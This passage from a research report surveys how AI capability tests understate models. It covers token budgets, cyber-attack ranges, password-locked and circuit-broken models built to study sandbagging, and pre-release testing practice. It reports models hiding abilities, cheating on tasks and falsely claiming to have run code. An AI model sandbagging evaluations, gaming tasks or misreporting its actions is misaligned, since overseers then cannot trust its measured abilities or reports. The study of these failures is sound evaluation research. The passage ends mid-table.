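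| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Tested budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (faults in real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
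| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two large gains have wide spreads, so the averages are a poor guide to any one model. The FrontierMath gain is especially uncertain because the team used only the 12 public problems, so 11.7 points equals about one and a half problems. Newer models may also have seen those problems in training.

The small gains have different explanations. HealthBench scores barely changed when the budget grew more than 600-fold, so tokens did not limit the models in that setup. On TerminalBench, the budget grew by only 37%, and all six models were still improving when it ran out. If the TerminalBench score kept rising at the same rate on a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase in budget would add about 9 points, close to the figure for FrontierMath. The same calculation gives about 1 point for SWE-Bench Pro, where longer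 runs did seem to help little.

### Why UK AISI also reports a gain of 25%

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary published in July 2026, reports a much larger gain for software. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. Published tests of these two benchmarks limit time or turns instead of tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues estimated that the limits correspond to roughly 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The results differ mainly because McFadyen and colleagues measured gains from the top of each range, while the summary measured them from near the bottom.

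For TerminalBench, the lower starting point is probably closer to normal practice. The 7.3 million figure corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, the longest for any task, but the median limit is 15 minutes. The gain of 1.3 points is therefore calculated as if every task had the longest limit.

The 25% in the summary could be a relative increase or a number of percentage points. The models solved about two thirds of the tasks on both benchmarks at the largest budgets, so a relative increase of 25% would be about 13 points. Either way, a developer who tested at 1 million tokens would have missed much more than the table suggests.

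Readers often cannot tell how many tokens a model was allowed to use to reach a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including developers' announcements, model documentation and leaderboards, and 42 gave no token budget.

### What newer models do with a larger budget

A newer model might do better at large budgets because it solves tasks that earlier models couldn't, because it solves the same tasks more often, or because it needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these effects separately on six benchmarks. They counted a task as solvable by a model if at least two runs solved it, which excludes most lucky successes. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks and solved those tasks more reliably on five, but used fewer tokens on only four.

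A fixed budget may understate newer models' abilities more than older ones'. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving well before the budget ran out, while later ones generally kept improving. The gap between generations would have looked smaller with a cap of 1 million tokens than it did at 10 million. However, UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

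Newer models gained less from parallel attempts. The next table compares one run that uses the whole budget with ten runs that each use a tenth of it. A task counts as solved if any run solves it.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
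| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |

Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks where the model only has to answer a question. On the other three, each attempt needs many steps before it can succeed. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

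The exam results also show why it is a mistake to apply the repeated-attempt formula to an average score. If a short run had even a 20% chance on every question, at least one of ten runs would succeed 89% of the time. The actual figure was 60.6%, because the models could not answer some questions however often they tried.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) presents evidence that very long runs eventually lose their advantage. The researchers rated coding agents' solutions with Elo scores, which express how often one competitor beats another. They proved that keeping the best of k independent attempts raises the score linearly with the logarithm of compute. After the first few context compactions, agents working on one long attempt improved no faster than that, while expert human contestants improved faster the longer they worked. On a shape-packing puzzle, with 100 million tokens in total, three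 sessions scored 264 Elo points higher than one long session and 355 higher than ten short ones, which on the usual scale means winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. A tester who tried only one way of dividing the tokens could therefore still underestimate the agent substantially.

### When the model cannot tell which answer is right

McFadyen and colleagues gave credit in all their scores for a correct answer at any point in a run. These scores, like the combined scores that Fowler and colleagues reported, therefore rest on the assumption that someone can recognise the right answer.

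Letting models submit more answers raised scores on every main benchmark, by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra answers added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each one was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. Much of the larger gain therefore depended on feedback that a person who didn't already know the answer could not give. On the mathematics, command-line and medical benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference to whether a model eventually succeeded.

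McFadyen and colleagues tested how much this scoring rule affected scores by rescoring the runs without feedback, counting only the first or the last answer. Scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro scores did not fall, because models that found a correct fix kept it. This must refer to scoring by the last answer, since further submissions without feedback had added 12.7 points to the first answer's score. The comparisons between long and short runs came out the same under every scoring rule. In a small pilot, having another model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

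Grading errors are a further problem for the HealthBench gains. An AI grader scored the medical answers, and the differences between its scores and the consensus of two stronger graders had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they are as often too low as too high, but that is true only of an average, not of the best of ten attempts. Suppose an answer deserves 0.30, which is below the study's pass mark of 0.38. With normally distributed errors of that size, it would pass about 37% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten equally poor answers would pass 99% of the time. Errors that cluster on particular questions would reduce this effect, but the rise from 50.1% to 78.4% is still weak evidence that the models gave better medical answers. The exam result is much more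 reliable because its grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers.

The 11.9-point gain on the exam is therefore a fair estimate for someone who can check answers but too high for others. This problem is smaller in software and cybersecurity because success there is usually easier to check.

### Cybersecurity tasks at 50 million tokens

The cybersecurity evidence began with UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' cyber abilities. Both organisations used capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10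 million would have recorded those tasks as failures.

Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. UK AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the next 5 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt. The pattern cannot continue indefinitely, since no score can exceed 100%.

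Older models also improved with larger budgets, but less. UK AISI could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold's ability to manage long runs and how much from the models. It also noted that METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

One explanation for these late successes is that longer tasks need more tokens. In its July summary, UK AISI compared skilled people's working times with the fewest tokens that any AI agent had needed, on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. It found a power law:

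*tokens needed ≈ constant × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0*

If b = 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget would then cut off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a model's time horizon.

The relationship is looser than the formula suggests. UK AISI says that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. With b = 1, an hour's work should use only 60 times as many tokens as a minute's, so these rough figures rise faster than the fitted law. The data also leave out tasks that no agent solved. The clearest exception is Claude Mythos Preview, which used just 2.5 million tokens to solve all six of UK AISI's longest cyber tasks on every attempt, though they take experts an estimated eight hours or more. The time a task takes humans is therefore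 a reason to allow a larger token budget, but it does not set a firm minimum.

### How the budget changes the trend

UK AISI uses the 80% time horizon to estimate how fast cyber abilities are growing. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since done much better than either trend predicted. UK AISI said it was too early to tell whether they had begun a faster trend.

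All these estimates used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. UK AISI knew this limit understated what the models could do, but kept it so that new and old results would be comparable. It also said that without the limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a horizon.

By July, it had nevertheless estimated horizons at several budgets. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

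Suppose the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the small budget. A slope 60% steeper would mean doubling every 2.9 months, so in a year the horizon would grow about 17-fold instead of 6-fold. A forecaster who relied on the small budget would underestimate both what models can do now and how much better the next ones will be.

The direction of this effect is better established than its size. In May, the longest task in UK AISI's suite was 12 hours, and only six tasks were eight hours or longer. Unless UK AISI had since added longer tasks, the 14-hour figure comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the longest task it had tested. Experts had been timed on just over a third of the tasks, and UK AISI relied on estimates for the rest. But the 4.7-month figure did not depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

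### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Capture-the-flag tasks test skills one at a time. *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used a longer test, The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company's network. The agent begins inside a network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving between machines, to take data from a protected database. UK AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

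According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the first version of Mythos Preview that it tested completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 steps and never finished. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, while UK AISI's later report gave 3 of 10.

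Ten attempts are too few to rank these models with confidence. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a difference as large as 3 versus 6 successes would still occur by chance about 37% of the time. A second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

No model finished The Last Ones using fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, no model would have completed the attack, although the number of steps completed would have shown some progress. The first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version levelled off before reaching that limit, at an average that was high but short of full completion.

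Repetition would make these abilities more useful to an attacker. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time. But the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. On a real network, one failed attempt could lead the owner to change passwords or block the intruder, so later attempts would not be independent.

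### Whether a large budget is worth paying for

A result that requires 100 million tokens may have little practical importance if a person could do the work for less. Bowley makes this argument about The Last Ones in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (A pen tester, or penetration tester, is paid to attack a system to find its weaknesses.) He multiplied the roughly $80 cost of the best Opus 4.6 run by five to account for Mythos Preview's higher price, then roughly doubled it because the later steps would probably need more tokens. This gave $880 per run, or about $2,900 per success at 3 successes in 10 runs. An expert working for 14 hours would cost $1,750 to $2,625.

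Several of these figures bias the comparison in the human's favour. UK AISI's own estimate is about 20 hours of human work, which would cost $2,500 to $3,800 at Bowley's rates. Both models had the same limit of 100 million tokens, so there is little reason for the extra doubling. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, and five times that is $425. A success would then cost about $1,400 at the original success rate and about $700 at 6 in 10.

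These rough numbers leave out the wages of people who set up the agent and check its work, but they suggest that the AI system was already cheaper on this task. Prices may also fall quickly. UK AISI estimated that a run of the same length would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models whose weights anyone can download. But neither can yet do the same work. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

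Irregular has proposed cost per success as a standard measure:

*cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes*

As the budget per attempt rises, the average cost per success first falls and then rises. In an invented example, a $1 attempt succeeds 2% of the time, a $4 attempt 20% and a $15 attempt 30%, so the cost per success is $50, $20 and $50 respectively. A company choosing a tool would stop at the $4 budget. A safety tester may need to test larger budgets, because a criminal or a government might be willing to pay $50 for one successful intrusion.

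### Reporting a curve instead of a score

UK AISI's main recommendation is to report a capability curve, which plots a model's success rate against its token budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is a lower bound. Readers can also look up the success rate at the budget that matters to them.

A curve can mislead if testers do not report how they ran and scored the test. McFadyen and colleagues' curves count the best answer so far, so they can never fall, even when a model replaces a good answer with a bad one. A second curve for the model's final answer would show those drops. Testers should also report what feedback the model received and whether it made one long attempt or several short ones.

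UK AISI is also working to define minimum informative budgets. The idea is to keep raising the budget until the model stops solving harder tasks. A low score at that point is more likely to reflect a real limit than a lack of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used a similar check on the overall score:

*slope at the limit = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2*

If a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 63% at 10 million, the slope is about 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, and the test ended too early. The researchers counted growth as weak when the slope was below 1 point per tenfold increase. This standard is demanding, since a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling, or three extra successes in a thousand runs, is enough to reach that threshold. A flat curve only shows that more tokens did not help in that scaffold. A different scaffold or a better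 division of the budget might make the curve rise again.

These experiments can be expensive. A 50-million-token attempt at a cyber task cost UK AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, but a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced a program that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, including school-competition mathematics and writing, the program saved 57% to 97% of planned runs. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a rare success may be what a safety test is meant to find. The program reduces the number of attempts but doesn't shorten each one.

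To shorten attempts, testers would have to predict high-budget results from runs with smaller budgets. This may be possible for cyber tasks, where performance improves steadily each time the token budget doubles, and UK AISI is developing methods. But if a task needs at least 30 million tokens, every 5-million-token run will fail, and testers will have to estimate the chance of success from partial progress alone.

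## Experiments on models whose hidden abilities are known

Even a capability curve that has gone flat cannot show how much a tester missed, because nobody knows the best score that an ordinary model could reach. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, some way of improving a model's performance always remains, so testers have no clear point at which to stop. Researchers have got round this problem by building models whose ceiling they know. They train a model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, then try to bring out the ability without using the password. The password supplies the missing number:

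*share of the gap recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with password − locked score)*

If a locked model scores 20% without the password and 80% with it, a method that raises the score without the password to 65% has recovered 75% of the gap.

### Locking an ability behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach. Under its definitions, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, and the ability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know such a prompt. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself. For example, it can ask the model to translate French words like a professional, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

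To lock a model, they fine-tuned it on two kinds of example, where x is a problem:

*x → answer from a weak model*

*password + x + password → answer from a strong model*

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the weak examples contained some other irrelevant phrase, so the model had to learn the exact password instead of reacting to any extra text.

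The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and on most tasks they learned to imitate a 1-billion-parameter model when the password was absent. The four main tasks were 3,837 programming problems, the 12,500 competition problems in MATH, 15,439 questions from MMLU, and 3,726 pieces of faulty code, each with a mistake the model had to explain. Greenblatt and colleagues used different problems for locking, elicitation and final testing.

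### How many demonstrations it takes

Fine-tuning on good answers worked very well. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, required a few hundred demonstrations. A correct letter on a four-option question carries at most two bits of information and is easy to memorise, while a whole program shows the model much more about the kind of answer the tester wants.

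The recovery also spread to problems outside the demonstrations. Fine-tuning on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others completely. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked programming and mathematics in the same model, demonstrations from one raised scores on the other, even when each subject had its own password. They suggest that "answer correctly" is easier for a model to learn than "answer correctly in biology". However, the separate passwords worked less well, with higher scores when the password was absent and lower scores when it was present, so some of the spread may come from weak locking.

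Another check suggests that the locks were somewhat fragile. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on a few of the weak model's answers, which should have taught them nothing useful, and scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Good demonstrations raised scores much more, so this effect does not explain the main result.

Poor demonstrations gave much worse results. When Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, wrote the answers, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own ceiling, and adding more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and they think their result weakens the conclusions anyone can draw from such a test.

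Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations can still fail to elicit a model's full ability. On the faulty-code task, fine-tuning on reference explanations left a large gap, probably because the strong model had learned the skill through reinforcement learning and explained errors differently from the references. Fine-tuning on the strong model's own explanations nearly closed the gap, but a tester working with a real model would not have those explanations, since they are what the tester is trying to elicit.

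### Elicitation with rewards instead of demonstrations

If testers can recognise a good answer but cannot write one, they can try reinforcement learning. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model produce 640 solutions, fine-tuned it on the best 64, and repeated the cycle 50 times. If 5% of the first solutions are correct, the best 64 will include about 32 correct ones, so half of the training examples are good and the next round starts from a better model. But if only one solution in 10,000 is correct, a round of 640 has a 94% chance of containing no correct solutions for the model to learn from.

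Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults. It did poorly on competition mathematics because the billion-parameter model that the locked model was imitating almost never solved a problem. The method can therefore miss a hidden ability when the locked model gives too few correct answers to reward.

### Other methods and stronger locks

Fine-tuning requires access to the weights or to a developer's training service, and many outside testers have neither. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with less demanding methods, including putting solved examples in the prompt, prefilling (writing the opening words of the model's answer so that it continues from there), and activation steering, which changes the numbers passing through the network while it runs. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King's description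 of the results in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions but steering could not, and only fine-tuning worked for writing programs. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning where testers can use it.

They also made the password lock harder to open by adding circuit breaking, which trains the network to divert its internal activity from the usual path whenever the password is absent.

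*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) later tested a similar range of methods on both kinds of locked model, using two versions of Mistral, one with only pre-training ("base") and one fine-tuned to follow instructions ("instruct"). The table gives accuracy without the password.

| Method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
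|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Training only selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

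The last row is the team's own method, which adjusts the parts of the network whose connections change most when the model is underperforming. No method came first in all four columns. On the ordinary password-locked models, both kinds of prompt beat standard fine-tuning by a wide margin, the opposite of what a tester would expect from The Elicitation Game's recommendation. Circuit breaking made prompting with five solved examples far less effective on the base model but did not stop prefilling from working. On the circuit-broken instruct model, no method scored above 39.2%. If the two instruct models hide about the same ability, a tester who tried every method in the table would still have missed about 12 points.

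Le and colleagues got nearly the opposite result for fine-tuning. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap. A figure above 100% means the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the locked model with its password. After they added circuit breaking, no method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%. The circuit-broken model still had the ability, since it scored within 4 points of the original ceiling when given the password.

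The number of demonstrations probably explains part of the disagreement. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions, while Niyigaba and colleagues compare training sets as small as four and sixteen. Such small sets would explain why fine-tuning did poorly on password-locked models, but not why it did well on one of the circuit-broken models. The teams also built their locks differently, so a tester can't infer from one set of locked models which method will work on another.

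Le and colleagues also found why steering had failed. They measured a network's internal activity along the line between its locked and unlocked states. In one model the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. As they moved the activity from one to the other, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, or roughly +31, and then rose steeply. Setting the position to zero covers only 29% of the distance, and this recovered about a third of the gap on average. Setting it to the unlocked value recovered 98%. The same procedure recovered 94% and 99% on two of the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on a third model. The earlier negative result was therefore mostly due to the steering method used.

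Elicitation can also produce scores that are too high. On a released circuit-broken model, the same steering method seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and they counted 35% of the gap as genuinely recovered.

### When fine-tuning sets an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish only a lower bound on ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines what must be true for elicitation to give an upper bound as well. The post separates uncertainty about what people will do with a model from uncertainty about how the model will behave.

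For people, the condition is much the same as the one Barnett and Thiergart accept, that testers can match the likely attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber and outperform the lone terrorists likely to try the same thing. No team can match everyone doing machine learning research, whose methods will keep improving after the test. A developer can instead bound the risk for current methods only and repeat the test as methods improve. This works only while the developer controls the weights, because nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded.

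For the model's own behaviour, the argument for fine-tuning has three steps:

1. Whatever lowers the model's performance on the test tasks also lowers it on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises that lower performance.
3. When training penalises it, training removes it.

If all three conditions hold, the score after fine-tuning should be close to the best the model will do in use. The conditions are more important because a model might underperform on purpose, but Redwood Research is also worried about more ordinary failures.

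The first condition is hard to meet when tasks are scarce. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and puts five at random in the training set. If something holds the model back on only one of the ten, that task has an even chance of ending up in the test set. The training set will then contain no example of the problem, and the developer may mistake the low score for a lack of ability.

The second condition fails if the model can do better than its teachers. Redwood Research points out that AI agents work differently from people. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts. Training such an agent to copy a person might make it worse. The results with Llama 7B show a mild version of this problem, since performance got no better than good imitation of a weak demonstrator. Reinforcement learning could in principle find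 better strategies that no person would think of, but there may be too many possibilities to search.

The third condition can fail in several ways. Good demonstrations of dangerous work are expensive, and the model may not learn enough from a handful. A small loss of performance that appears only on rare tasks may hardly affect the average that training tries to improve. Training may also fail to converge, especially for a possible future model that learns over a month of work by updating an internal memory. Such a model could acquire skills that developers would not know how to train directly.

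Training can be unreliable even in simpler cases. Niyigaba and colleagues told a model with 32 billion parameters to answer science questions incorrectly, then fine-tuned it on correct answers. Over five runs, its accuracy averaged 77%, with a spread of ±32 points. A tester who ran this once could have concluded that the model knew much less than it did.

Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation a "messy empirical question" and sees locked models as a good way to study it. It expects fine-tuning to work about equally well whatever causes the underperformance, because removing a simple habit takes little information. The circuit-breaking results of Le and colleagues are evidence against a general version of this claim. But circuit-broken models were deliberately made to resist elicitation, unlike an ordinary model that does badly because of a poor prompt.

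### How closely locked models resemble ordinary ones

Greenblatt and colleagues give a strong reason to expect ordinary hidden abilities to be harder to recover than the ones in their experiments. They trained the strong behaviour directly before hiding it, which probably made it easy to recover. An ordinary model may have the knowledge a task needs but never have practised combining it. They therefore consider their results more informative about deliberate hiding than about unintentional failures of elicitation.

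The researchers also tested a related worry, that fine-tuning can easily restore an ability only if earlier fine-tuning hid it. They trained very small models to apply sequences of simple functions to four numbers, locking some from the start of training and others afterwards. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock. That was still a small number, but the models had only 18 million parameters and the task was a toy one.

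Le and colleagues compared two artificial ways of hiding a model's ability, a prompt telling it to answer wrongly and fine-tuning that installed a password. The internal directions that separated good from bad performance were almost unrelated in the two cases, and the direction from the prompted case recovered about 0% of the performance gap in the password case. This gives little reason to assume that either case resembles underperformance in an ordinary model, which they did not test.

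Experiments on locked models also measure only part of the elicitation gap. The password shows what a model can do with the right prompt, but these experiments don't measure gains from a new tool, a better scaffold or a larger token budget. Such changes produced many of the biggest improvements in real models.

With an ordinary model, another difficulty is deciding whether fine-tuning has revealed an ability or taught it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can pass on behaviour that the model would never have produced alone. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training. They propose measuring how much the model has to absorb from the training data:

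*excess description length = sum over training examples of (loss just before training on that example − final loss on new examples)*

In a hypothetical case, two models start by guessing on four-option questions, a loss of 2 bits per question, and both finish at 0.2 bits after training on 100 examples. One reaches that loss after two examples, so it has absorbed about 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 bits. The other improves evenly over all 100 and absorbs about 90 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first model almost certainly had the ability already.

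Ordinary models sometimes behave like the first one. *Bits That Count*, which uses this measure, reports that a few bits from a single example can unlock a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap that fine-tuning closes. That seems like too few parameters to contain a new skill. However, "up to half" describes the best cases, and the rest of the gap could reflect abilities that are either more deeply hidden or absent.

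Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied a similar idea to ordinary models with known quirks. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found some that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of each behaviour, but updated only 5% of the trainable weights. False claims about running code reached 64% of the level that full fine-tuning produced, while the other two behaviours did not appear. Full fine-tuning produced all three, so it did not distinguish the behaviour the search had found from the two it had not.

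This is some of the best evidence that the approach works outside artificial locks, but it concerns tendencies rather than abilities. Any large model can write an angry sentence, and the experiment measured how readily the model would write one. Kane and colleagues also did not compare their method with others under realistic audit conditions.

To test the same idea on natural abilities, researchers would need cases where they already know what the model can do. Redwood Research points out that a stress test can check recovery only up to a level of performance someone has already observed. Researchers cannot lock away an ability they have never elicited, so these experiments cannot include the abilities that are hardest to elicit.

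## What pre-release tests reported and what was found later

Researchers who study locked models hold the password, so they know which abilities testers should find. Nobody has that knowledge about a newly trained commercial model. The closest substitute is to compare what testers reported before release with what users and researchers discovered afterward.

### Who tests a model, and with what

Developers run most pre-deployment evaluations themselves and summarise the results in a document called a system card. Some also invite outside groups to test their models, including UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research (which looks for deceptive behaviour) and SecureBio (a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology). According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), no common rules govern what outside groups may see or publish, and system cards can give few details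 of how the developer reached a result.

An outside group usually tests a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during development. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a later model, for which the group received several checkpoints. OpenAI told SecureBio which one best represented the planned release and supplied a "helpful-only" version of it, which does not refuse dangerous requests. Without such a version, a tester can easily mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge.

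SecureBio had less time with GPT-6 Astra. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to five business days but SecureBio got four, so it tested less than it wanted to. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside groups often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Short tests are likely to produce low scores, because good elicitation requires reading failed attempts, fixing the causes of trivial failures, and running everything again.

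### What METR took on trust

METR published an unusually full account of its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. METR received one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI confirmed that the second was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

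METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then looked for reasons the true figure might be much higher. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget so far, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. OpenAI's own Codex scaffold seemed to do much worse than METR's, with a horizon of under an hour, though METR could not run it on exactly the same tasks. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR had counted 14 of the 385 runs as failures because the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes and also removing the faulty tasks raised the estimate to about 5 hours 15 minutes.

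These checks cover only the methods that METR thought of and had time to try. For the rest, METR relied on written assurances from OpenAI. The company said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to "drastically improve performance". METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. Even truthful assurances leave some room for error, because a developer might not call raising a score by a third a drastic improvement, and it cannot share a method that nobody has found yet.

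How much this matters depends on how much room for error METR's argument left. METR assessed whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within six months, either by speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or by surviving on their own outside human control. It extended the trend in the time horizons of OpenAI's models, allowed for OpenAI possibly using similar models internally 60 days before release, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and it considered even 20 hours too short for either danger.

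A hidden method that multiplied the horizon by 1.5 would have raised the worst case to 20 hours, the highest level that METR's argument covered. Gains of that size are common in the experiments described earlier. UK AISI, for example, increased its cyber horizon about sevenfold just by using larger token budgets. METR's token experiment makes larger budgets an unlikely source of hidden gains for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but only OpenAI could say whether its staff had found another method. METR also had a separate safety margin because, in its experience, agents do worse in messy real work than on its tasks.

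OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the arrangement as robust oversight.

### What a run of failures can rule out

Even a perfectly elicited model can fail a short test by chance. As with the repeated attempts discussed earlier, n independent attempts with success rate p have a (1 − p)^n chance of all failing. The highest success rate that is still compatible with n failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

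*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For ten attempts, p = 1 − 0.05^0.1, or about 26%. For large n, the answer is close to 3 ÷ n.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
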